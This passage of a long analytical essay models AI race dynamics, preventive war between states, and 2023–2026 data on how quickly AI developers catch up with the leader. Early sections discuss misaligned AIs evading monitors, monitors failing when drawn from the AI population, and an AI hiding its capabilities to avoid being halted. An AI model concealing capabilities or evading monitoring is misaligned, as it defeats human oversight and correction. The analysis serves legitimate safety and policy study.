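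Mohseni then models a mix of aligned and misaligned AIs. In each round, aligned AIs leave people a share $x_a$ of their resources, while misaligned AIs leave nothing. Each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability $q$ and take a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. Misaligned AIs spread if $\sigma q < x_a$.

Without any monitoring, aligned AIs that give away 10% each round shrink to 35% of their original size relative to misaligned ones after ten rounds, and to 12% after twenty. But people need only $1/s$ to keep their old living standard, so if $s$ doubles each round, the aligned AIs can give 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and their relative size settles at about 81%. As with the nation that pays a basic income, the loss is one-off if people ask only for a constant standard of living. Aligned AIs can keep giving people a constant share of output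 only if somebody restrains the AIs that don't share.

Penalties can keep misaligned AIs from taking over. If monitors catch half of all misaligned AIs and take 40% of their resources, the expected penalty is 20%. That is more than the 10% that aligned AIs give away, so misaligned AIs die out. Developers who retire a bad model and customers who leave it have the same effect. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, they catch a smaller share of misaligned AIs as those AIs become more common. With these numbers, misaligned AIs take over once they make up more than half of the population. If aligned AIs gave away only 1%, the threshold would be 95%.

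*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) shows such selection on a small scale. It put twenty language-model agents into a market for answers to arithmetic problems. New agents, with altered copies of the five most profitable agents' prompts, replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market hadn't directly rewarded. The experiment selected among prompts, in a market with no customers who could sue and no developer who wanted a good reputation, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how strong it would be in a real economy.

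An ongoing reduction also matters only if it lasts long enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled, or a public backlash stopped companies from replacing people, the losses would stop at the level they had reached.

People could cause such an interruption deliberately. In another part of Mohseni's model, they can halt the move to more capable and independent AI after a first period, and they do so if they expect the next agreement to leave them worse off. They may halt even when continuing would benefit both sides, because an AI whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. People would also have to know how capable the AI had become, and an AI that expected them to halt it would have a reason to hide this, whether or not it was aligned. Mohseni therefore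 recommends building ways to bind AIs to future terms while people can still stop the transition, and warns against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

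## How states respond when a rival is expected to pull ahead

Mohseni's point about promises from an AI whose power is growing also applies to states, and a government may want to stop a rising rival while it still can. How far the government should go depends on what it stands to lose. If the first state to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every task) takes everything, almost any measure that stops the rival is worth the risk. If a lead only changes each state's share of power, the government has to weigh the share it would lose against the damage from a fight.

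### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to build it defeats itself. They adopt two of its supporters' assumptions without defending them, namely that the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first.

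If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and attacking it could be rational. They would have to attack before the project succeeded, and might hope to keep the war limited by using only cyberattacks, conventional weapons or, at most, tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

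A rival could also steal the research, in which case it would keep up and the United States would gain little from racing. Security strict enough to prevent theft gives the rival more reason to attack, and makes an attack easier by concentrating the project in fewer places.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not have noticed that superintelligence matters, but then there would be no race. The leader might hide its project, but a rival could watch its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or the rival might prefer racing to fighting because it thinks its own chance of winning is good enough. That requires a close race, and the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model predicts the least safety when the race is close.

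The same assumptions imply two further dangers. An AI that could defeat every army would also have to outclass all other advanced AIs, so it would probably have improved extremely fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it. And the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2 and the one left behind gets 0. (Their table appears to swap these last two figures, since as printed it contradicts their description.) A state that thinks its rival will hold back with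 probability $q$ expects $10q$ from restraint and $2q + (1-q)$ from racing, so it holds back whenever $q$ is above 1/9. This is why they think inspections could work even if they are far from perfect.

The result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever it believed about the other. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, and RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses that term. The winner-takes-all thresholds of Roussel and colleagues suggest that the race could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Two evenly matched states are in a trust dilemma if losing control is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. Below that range they race, and above it neither needs to trust the other.

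Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government that cares only about survival would race. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it races. It would stop if inspections brought the chance of China building one below 10%. It would also stop if it thought racing carried a 15% risk of an equally disastrous war, because the total risk of racing would then be 23.5%. I find this example more useful than the payoffs of 10 and 2, because it shows what the two governments would have to disagree about.

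### Whether an attack would work

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a policy of mutually assured AI malfunction, under which any state that tried to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. In their commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence and assess whether it would work.

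*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, gives three reasons why the threat to attack a rival's AI projects isn't credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify a war. And there is no obvious point at which to attack.

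These objections also weaken the Manhattan Trap, since the first danger it describes is an attack by a rival. They weaken it less if the leader has moved its work into a few guarded sites, as Katzke and Futerman expect. Even a successful raid might delay the leader by only some months, in which case the attacker would have to raid again or use the time to catch up.

Other RAND researchers recommend preparing for the danger instead of threatening to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI takes. This makes most sense if a state that falls behind loses only some of its power, because resilience can limit that loss. It would do little against a rival with a decisive strategic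 advantage.

### A leader whose advantage can only grow

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a 2025 report on superpowers and middle powers, makes a stronger winner-takes-all assumption. It assumes that once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader can only pull further ahead until it has a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.

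If lagging states can see or predict the leader's progress, they will eventually realise that they will lose everything unless they act. They are then likely to strike the leader's research programme and start a war between superpowers. If they don't strike, the leader's AI may escape human control, or the leader may dominate everyone else.

Middle powers have little chance of winning the race or of forcing a superpower to stop. They could ally themselves with one superpower and hope that it wins, which the report calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower would have to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. If each condition had a 50% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the strategy would succeed one time in eight. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the superpower later violated its sovereignty.

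The premise that the lead can only grow holds only if rivals learn very little from the leader. If they copy fast enough, the gap levels off, as it does when copying is added to Davidson's equation. The laggards would then never reach a point where they must strike or lose everything. A middle power would also have more options, since neither superpower could safely ignore its allies. According to the report, the future is much harder to predict if AI progress stalls before AI automates research.

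### A promise that the stronger side won't keep

The relative-power account of preventive war is older than the debate about AI. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why rational states fight. Because war is destructive, there is always some division that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they fail to agree is that each hides its strength and resolve. Another is that one side can't commit to a deal.

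Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. A declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have had a strong incentive to break the promise. Fearon doesn't think this caused the war by itself, only that it made Berlin more willing to risk one.

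To put the argument mathematically, suppose states A and B divide something worth 1 every year, and each values next year's share at a fraction $d$ of this year's. The whole future, including this year, is then worth $1/(1-d)$. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. A wins with probability $p$, and the war costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$. After one year, A's chance of winning rises to $p+x$ and stays there.

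B can get $(1-p)/(1-d) - c_B$ by fighting now. If it waits, the most that A can offer it this year is everything. From next year on, A won't accept less than it could get by fighting, so B can expect at most

$$1 + d\left[\frac{1-p-x}{1-d} + c_A\right].$$

B attacks if fighting now is worth more than this, which simplifies to

$$\frac{dx}{1-d} > p + c_B + d\,c_A.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.5, $d$ is 0.9, and a war costs each side 1, a tenth of the 10 that the whole future is worth. If A's chance of winning is about to rise by 30 points, B expects 4 from fighting now. Next year A could get 7 by fighting, which would leave at most 3 for B, worth 2.7 today. Even if A gave B everything this year, which is worth 1, B would get only 3.7 by waiting, so B attacks. Both states would prefer an equal split for ever, worth 5 to each, but B knows that A would demand more next year. With these numbers, B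 attacks if the shift is more than about 27 points.

The condition is a special case of a general one that Robert Powell first stated in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) for conflicts such as revolutions and civil wars. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses it to explain several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Powell's example treats the cost of war as the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys, whereas the version here uses fixed costs, as Fearon does.

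Fearon's version makes war more likely, because the rising state makes all the demands. From next year, B gets only what it could have got by fighting, and A keeps everything that the two sides save by staying at peace. B then attacks if

$$\frac{dx}{1-d} > p + (1-d)\,c_B,$$

which in the example is a shift of about 7 points. Between 7 and 27 points, peace depends on how much of the saving A leaves to B.

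The same condition determines when a small lead in AI is worth fighting over. Suppose two rivals have equal power, which doubles every six months, and B is about to fall a month behind. Suppose also that the chance of winning a war depends on power and decisiveness in the same way as the chance of winning a race.

| Decisiveness | Rise in A's chance of winning | B attacks if A keeps the whole saving | B attacks if A gives B the whole saving |
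|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points | no | no |
| 3 | 9 points | yes | no |
| 10 | 26 points | yes | no, but only just |
| 100 | 50 points | yes | yes |

A government that expects each side to end up with a share of power would ignore losing a month to its rival or ask for compensation. One that expects the winner to take everything would go to war over that month, even if the rival made the most generous offer it could be trusted to keep.

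### What a later war would cost the leader

The last term in the condition, $d\,c_A$, is the cost to A of a war after the shift. Nuclear weapons matter here because an enemy can use them to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine an enemy's ability to retaliate. In the formula, such an advantage would let A win a later war at no cost to itself. The table keeps $d$ at 0.9 and $p$ at 0.5, so A's chance of winning can rise by at most 50 percentage points.

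| Cost to B of a war now | Cost to A of a war after the shift | Shift that makes B attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27 points |
| 1 | 0 | 17 points |
| 3 | 3 | 69 points, which is impossible |
| 3 | 0 | 39 points |

When state A is expected to pull ahead of state B, whether B attacks depends less on whether A would win a later war than on whether B could still hurt A in one. If war is very destructive and stays that way, B doesn't attack even when A is about to become certain to win, because A would still rather make concessions to B than suffer its retaliation. If A's new AI would remove the threat of retaliation, B may attack first, even though war would do B great damage.

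In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Other analysts fear that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart these methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Aschenbrenner, in a passage cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), instead expects AI to provide a decisive advantage even against nuclear deterrents.

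Fearon's view seems more plausible to me for a lead of months, because A would have to build and deploy the new weapons as well as design them. But B acts on what it believes, and Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### Several small shifts and one large one

In the example, a rise of 50 points in one year leads to war, but the same rise spread over several years need not. During the transition, A can compensate B by letting it have everything the two states are dividing. A has a reason to keep doing so because B can still fight in each of those years. In the table, fighting at the start is still worth 4 to B.

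| Years for A's chance to rise from 50% to 100% | Most that B can expect from peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | war |
| 2 | 2.7 | war |
| 3 | 3.4 | war |
| 4 | 4.1 | peace is possible |
| 5 | 4.7 | peace is possible |

Small steps prevent an attack only if they are also slow enough for A to make up B's loss along the way. Two steps of 25 points are each below the 27-point threshold, but here they come so close together that B still does better by attacking at the start.

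Fearon also considers territory that is itself a source of military power, where giving some away could make the other side strong enough to demand the rest. Fearon finds that this leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the odds of victory. If states can transfer land in small pieces, they can keep adjusting the bargain.

A rising state can also reduce the shift in power by giving away some of its new strength. Great powers in earlier centuries did this when one gained territory and let the others make compensating gains. For AI, the equivalent would be sharing computing power or models with the rival, the opposite of what a state does when trying to win a race.

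### Secrecy, speed and doubt about who leads

Trading in small steps requires both sides to see each step. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence, notes that satellites can reveal how many data centres a rival has but not which algorithms it runs. Outsiders will see less of what a developer has if companies keep their best models internal for longer. B might then learn of several small advances at once, as if they were one large advance.

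More openness about AI progress doesn't always make conflict less likely. In a paper in the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states can easily miscalculate. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that laggards will strike when they can see the leader's progress clearly. Both can be right, because a rival will be calmer if it learns that the shift in power will be small or slow, but alarmed if it learns that the shift will be total.

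Speed is harder to overcome. In the example, the two sides stay at peace only if A takes at least about four years to go from an even chance of victory to a certain one. Negotiating faster hardly changes this, because the limit is how much wealth there is to divide before A becomes dominant. In a takeoff lasting months, that would be very little, and most of the new wealth would arrive after B had lost the power to claim any of it.

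Uncertainty about who leads can itself prevent a bargain. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two states may therefore reach different conclusions about the balance of power. In the example, if each state believes it has more than a 60% chance of winning a war today, each expects more than 5 from fighting. Since they have only 10 to divide, no division can satisfy both.

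Doubt about the future makes a preventive attack less likely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy other countries' sovereignty. In the example, B attacks only if it thinks a total shift is more than 53% likely. If B gave all three conditions the same probability, each conditional on the ones before it, that probability would have to be above 81%. Views on how likely such an attack is differ widely, and Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and work by Zachary Burdette at the low end. Burdette and Hiwot Demelash set out the factors that might matter in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

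The United States could try to lower the third probability by promising restraint, but Patell and Guest warn that the gains from breaking the promise might far exceed any penalty that looks heavy today. They add that the people in power, or their aims, might change once domination was within reach. They therefore also consider measures that would make aggression difficult or impossible, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules governing an AI's behavior. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* similarly suggests an AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others.

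A rival would have to be able to check that such an AI would refuse and that its owners couldn't retrain it. But Patell and Guest don't think the promise has to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does, so how long the promise must last depends on how quickly followers close the gap.

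## Leads and catch-up among AI developers from 2023 to 2026

Public releases since 2023 show how quickly AI developers have caught up with the leader. The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has used it to identify the leading model at each point. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models then held first place up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks and always for less than a hundred days.

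Many of these models replaced one from the same company, so companies have stayed in first place for longer than models have. The table uses Epoch's scores and release dates and covers the longest stretches in first place, along with Google's short one in late 2025. Its last column shows how long a rival took to pass the leading company's newest model, which is a better measure of its lead in time.

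| Company in first place | Models | Days in first place | Days until a rival passed its newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from March 2023 | GPT-4 | 352 | 352 |
| Anthropic, from June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 84 |
| OpenAI, from September 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 | 98 |
| OpenAI, from April 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 | 42 |
| Google, from November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 | 23 |
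| OpenAI, from December 2025 | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 Pro | at least 187 | at least 54 |

OpenAI held first place in Epoch's ranking for all but 23 days in the year to mid-June 2026, but its rivals were usually only weeks behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro 47 days after that model's release, a difference much smaller than Epoch's margin of error. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and notes that some leads would be longer if it counted only clear differences.

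Kokotajlo's corrected argument predicts shorter leads when progress speeds up and developers share most of their discoveries. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. That speedup alone would have cut a 352-day lead to about 185 days, so the rest of the decline in the lead must have other causes, such as more companies having the money to compete.

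None of these leads was nearly large enough for domination. Kokotajlo estimates that a lead of thirty years of industrial progress is enough for conquest. By that estimate, GPT-4's lead would have been enough only if AI had been progressing about thirty times as fast as industry once did.

A lead in points can also disappear much sooner than the usual rate of progress suggests. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equalled about four months of progress. By 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) lists the two together at the top of the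 index. OpenAI could catch up in about a week because it had already been working on its next model.

Another index shows a similarly narrow margin. Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. It scored 65 at its most expensive setting. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that at the next setting down it only tied with its closest rivals at 62.

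### More developers near the top

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, use ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the twentieth by 61% and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader, close enough to win at least 36% of votes against it, grew 2.4-fold.

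A developer's new model tends to improve more in categories, such as coding or mathematics, where the developer was further behind its best rival. Each extra 10 points of deficit is associated with an estimated 4.8 points of extra improvement. This pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test.

The estimate bears directly on the difference between one-off and ongoing reductions. Suppose a developer's own work adds 10 points less per release than the leader's. Without catch-up it would fall 10 points further behind every time. If it also recovers 48% of the gap with each release, it settles at

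$$\frac{10}{0.48} \approx 21 \text{ points}$$

behind, where it would still win about 47% of votes against the leader. Copying has the same effect in the growth models, where it can turn a lasting handicap into a fixed gap. The statistical model gives each developer its own constant in each category, so it is compatible with some developers settling well behind others. It doesn't show that everyone ends up level.

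The narrowing may not mean that developers are catching up. Raman and colleagues don't claim to have found its cause. Voters may stop noticing differences once both answers are good enough for their question, which would make the ratings converge even if the models' abilities didn't. A larger field also puts more models close to the top even if no individual developer catches up.

Developers also differ in what they do well. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was either better in every quarter than its overall level would predict or worse in every quarter. For example, Anthropic was persistently weak in the English category, and Cohere was persistently strong in creative writing. A developer that is slightly behind overall can therefore keep the customers who need what it does best.

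### Revenue and usage

The lead in sales has changed hands more than the top of Epoch's index would suggest. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026) reports that OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google's Gemini models began taking its consumers. By spring 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses after its coding tool went viral, and OpenAI's own coding model was quickly closing that gap. OpenAI ranked first on the index from December 2025 to June 2026, so it lost its lead among business customers while its models had the best general scores.

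Several business leaders told Axios that they avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch. This makes lost customers easier to win back, but it also makes a lead in sales less valuable, because the leader can't count on keeping its customers.

The market has grown so fast that even a short interruption to a company's growth could be expensive. Anthropic had aimed for $30 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 and reached it eight months early. By August the figure was over $65 billion, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which implies a doubling in less than four months. If two equal companies were both growing at that rate and one stopped growing for a month, its share of their combined revenue would fall from 50% to about 45%.

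Usage of Chinese AI models has grown faster than usage of American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many companies' models. In May 2026 its customers used the top American and top Chinese labs' models about equally, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. In June American usage rose by two thirds but Chinese usage tripled, so the American labs' share of the combined total fell from about 50% to 36%.

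Closed AI models, which only their owners can run or license, probably had a much larger share of revenue than of use. They took 96% of revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. But eight of the platform's ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, as Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The two figures cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. Price differences could explain the gap. In July 2026, an average task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $2.75 with Claude Fable and $0.95 with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. At those prices, a company that sold one task in four using Fable would take in almost as much as a rival that sold the other three using Kimi K3.

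Usage on OpenRouter has also become less concentrated. Raman and colleagues calculate the number of equally large developers that would give the same concentration of usage, and find that it rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Quality still matters, since 70% of the usage they could match to ratings went to models within 150 points of the leader. Customers have therefore behaved much as a relative-power model with moderate decisiveness would predict, giving more business to better AI models but still plenty to the others.

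### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is the most closely studied in AI. It is also a rough measure of China's lag behind the United States, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Estimates of the open-weight lag from the past year or so range from two to ten months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open-weight models in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For hacking, Epoch estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, was six to seven months behind closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for hacking in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight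 Models?* (Raschka 2026) found that on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Much of the difference between Epoch's October figure and Raschka's arises because Epoch's covers only hacking, while Raschka uses a broad index. Estimates of general ability also depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests. Mowshowitz judged in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind, probably six, and that it did better on benchmarks than it would in practice.

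The estimates also depend on when the clock stops. Raschka finds the first closed model that matched an open one's score and counts the days since its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag then grew by a day every day to reach 93. If a series of open-weight models each came out 64 days behind, and a new one appeared every 100 days, the average lag would be

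$$64 + \frac{100}{2} = 114 \text{ days}.$$

That is nearly four months, the same as Epoch's average for early 2026. A two-month lag at release and a four-month average lag can therefore be consistent with the same pace of catch-up.

Converting these lags into shares of power is harder. Tom's Hardware reports that the leader, Fable 5.2, scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, or 72% as much. On the firm's Progress Index, which Raschka uses because it compares models over time, the scores are 368 and 337, or 92%. Neither percentage measures Kimi's ability as a fraction of Fable's, because the zero on each scale is arbitrary. A lag in time doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show how much an extra three months is worth, which is more at the pace of 2026 than it was in 2023.

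### What keeps followers close

Accounts differ on how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In November 2026 Reuters reported, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that an unnamed US official said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Mowshowitz thinks that Moonshot clearly distilled Anthropic's Claude models to make Kimi K3, but that this was nowhere near the whole explanation for the model's gains. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and he thinks its size explains many of them.

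Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so it can bring a follower close to what the leader sells but doesn't reveal what the leader keeps private. A leader can also make distillation harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and that companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning.

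Once research is published, rivals can keep using it. Chinese labs make heavy use of mixture-of-experts designs, in which only the relevant part of a model runs for each question. Researchers published this idea years ago. It saves computing power, which Chinese labs lack because of American export controls. Companies also sometimes knowingly publish information that helps rivals. In late 2026 OpenAI released figures on how well its successive models predict unseen text. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

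A follower with less computing power can also use a larger share of it for research. The newsletter Interconnects notes that Chinese labs have far less computing power than American ones but can devote a larger share to training, because AI adoption started later in China and serving users takes up less capacity. This advantage will shrink if the Chinese labs keep gaining users.

Chinese labs have also rented advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese replacements are much weaker. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's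 Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware.

The rule is too recent for its effect to show in the measured lags. Zhipu, which develops GLM, has reportedly delayed its releases, and Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips.

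Whether that reduction would be one-off or ongoing depends on how much progress each release contains. If Moonshot still gets within two months of the frontier with each release, its average lag would rise from five months with releases every six months to eight months with yearly releases, and then stop rising. If a yearly release instead contained only as much progress as a six-monthly one did before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. Distillation makes the first case more plausible, because a lab that learns from the current leader can skip some of the steps it missed. The United States is now trying to restrict both distillation and rented chips, so a few years of lag measurements should show which case applies.

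### Two months without Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the public model has safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The April restriction is one of the few cases in which a leading company held back a finished model for safety while its rivals kept releasing theirs.

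Anthropic may have spent less time in first place because of the delay. Epoch's index gives no score for Mythos Preview, but if the model was about as capable as Fable 5, which scored 161.0, it would have led by about three points in early April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on 23 April, so by then Anthropic would at best have shared the lead anyway. Anthropic's best publicly available model scored 156.3 at the time, and its public models remained clearly behind OpenAI's for nearly seven weeks.

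The delay caused Anthropic no visible lasting loss. Its revenue more than doubled between April and August, and its models were at the top of both major indices in November. But this doesn't show that the delay did no harm, since nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without it. A company whose revenue doubles every four months could lose several points of market share without noticing.

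The delay also set Anthropic back less than the month-long pause in the sceptic's model, because Anthropic stopped selling a model but kept developing the next one. This is like having some researchers check one generation while others build its successor, which leaves a developer behind by a fixed time. Restricting access also kept rivals from distilling the model. OpenAI later limited its own security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers as well.

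The safeguards on Fable 5 are a continuing disadvantage for Anthropic, but they need not slow its growth. If they annoy the same fraction of customers in each generation, they lower Anthropic's share once. They would keep lowering it only if that fraction grew, for example because a larger part of useful work came to look dangerous.

How much withholding Mythos Preview improved safety depends on how soon others could offer the same ability. In June the newsletter writer Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that downloadable models had already closed the gap. The AI Security Institute's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag for such models suggests that they would match a model from April between August and November. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published but not yet distributed fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks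 for roughly $1,000 each. The delay therefore gave software companies some months to repair their systems, which is useful if they used the time, but it couldn't keep the ability from spreading.

American labs may also lose customers to Chinese ones when access is uncertain. Hindustan Times reported that the US government's unpredictable decisions about access to models such as Fable were driving some users to Chinese open-weight models. The report doesn't separate this effect from that of lower prices. If the effect is large, a cautious company that delays loses more to cheap followers than to its closest rival, and a comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI would miss this loss.

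### Why the record may mislead

All these lags are measured between released models. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees doubt that the strongest can be released safely. OpenAI's figures on text prediction show a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to the company's next internal model. If the leader keeps each model for six months before releasing it and a follower releases at once, a measured lag of three months would mean a real lag of nine. The real lag could also be shorter than the measured one, if the follower held back its best models for longer than the leader did.

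The gap between public and internal models would matter more if companies stopped releasing their best models, a possibility employees at both companies were debating. Followers would then have no new models to distil, and the leaders would appear to slow down on the indices while they were pulling ahead.

Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they scored about the same on the index. No model met the standard on any task. Even perfect benchmark scores wouldn't measure a company's power, because that also depends on its chips, its money and what governments allow it to do.

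The main weakness of this record as a guide to takeoff is that humans have done much of the research behind it. The mathematical argument for convergence in Raman and colleagues' paper assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of investment eventually adds less, so a leader runs into harder problems while followers still have easy gains to make. If AI takes over the research, a better model could speed up the next improvement, and the assumption would fail for as long as that effect outweighed the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

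The lack of a winner so far is also weak evidence against the winner-takes-all model, because the model allows close competition before the decisive moment. In that model, customers would keep switching between similar products, and revenue shares would keep shifting, until one company's internal research began to compound faster than its rivals could copy it.
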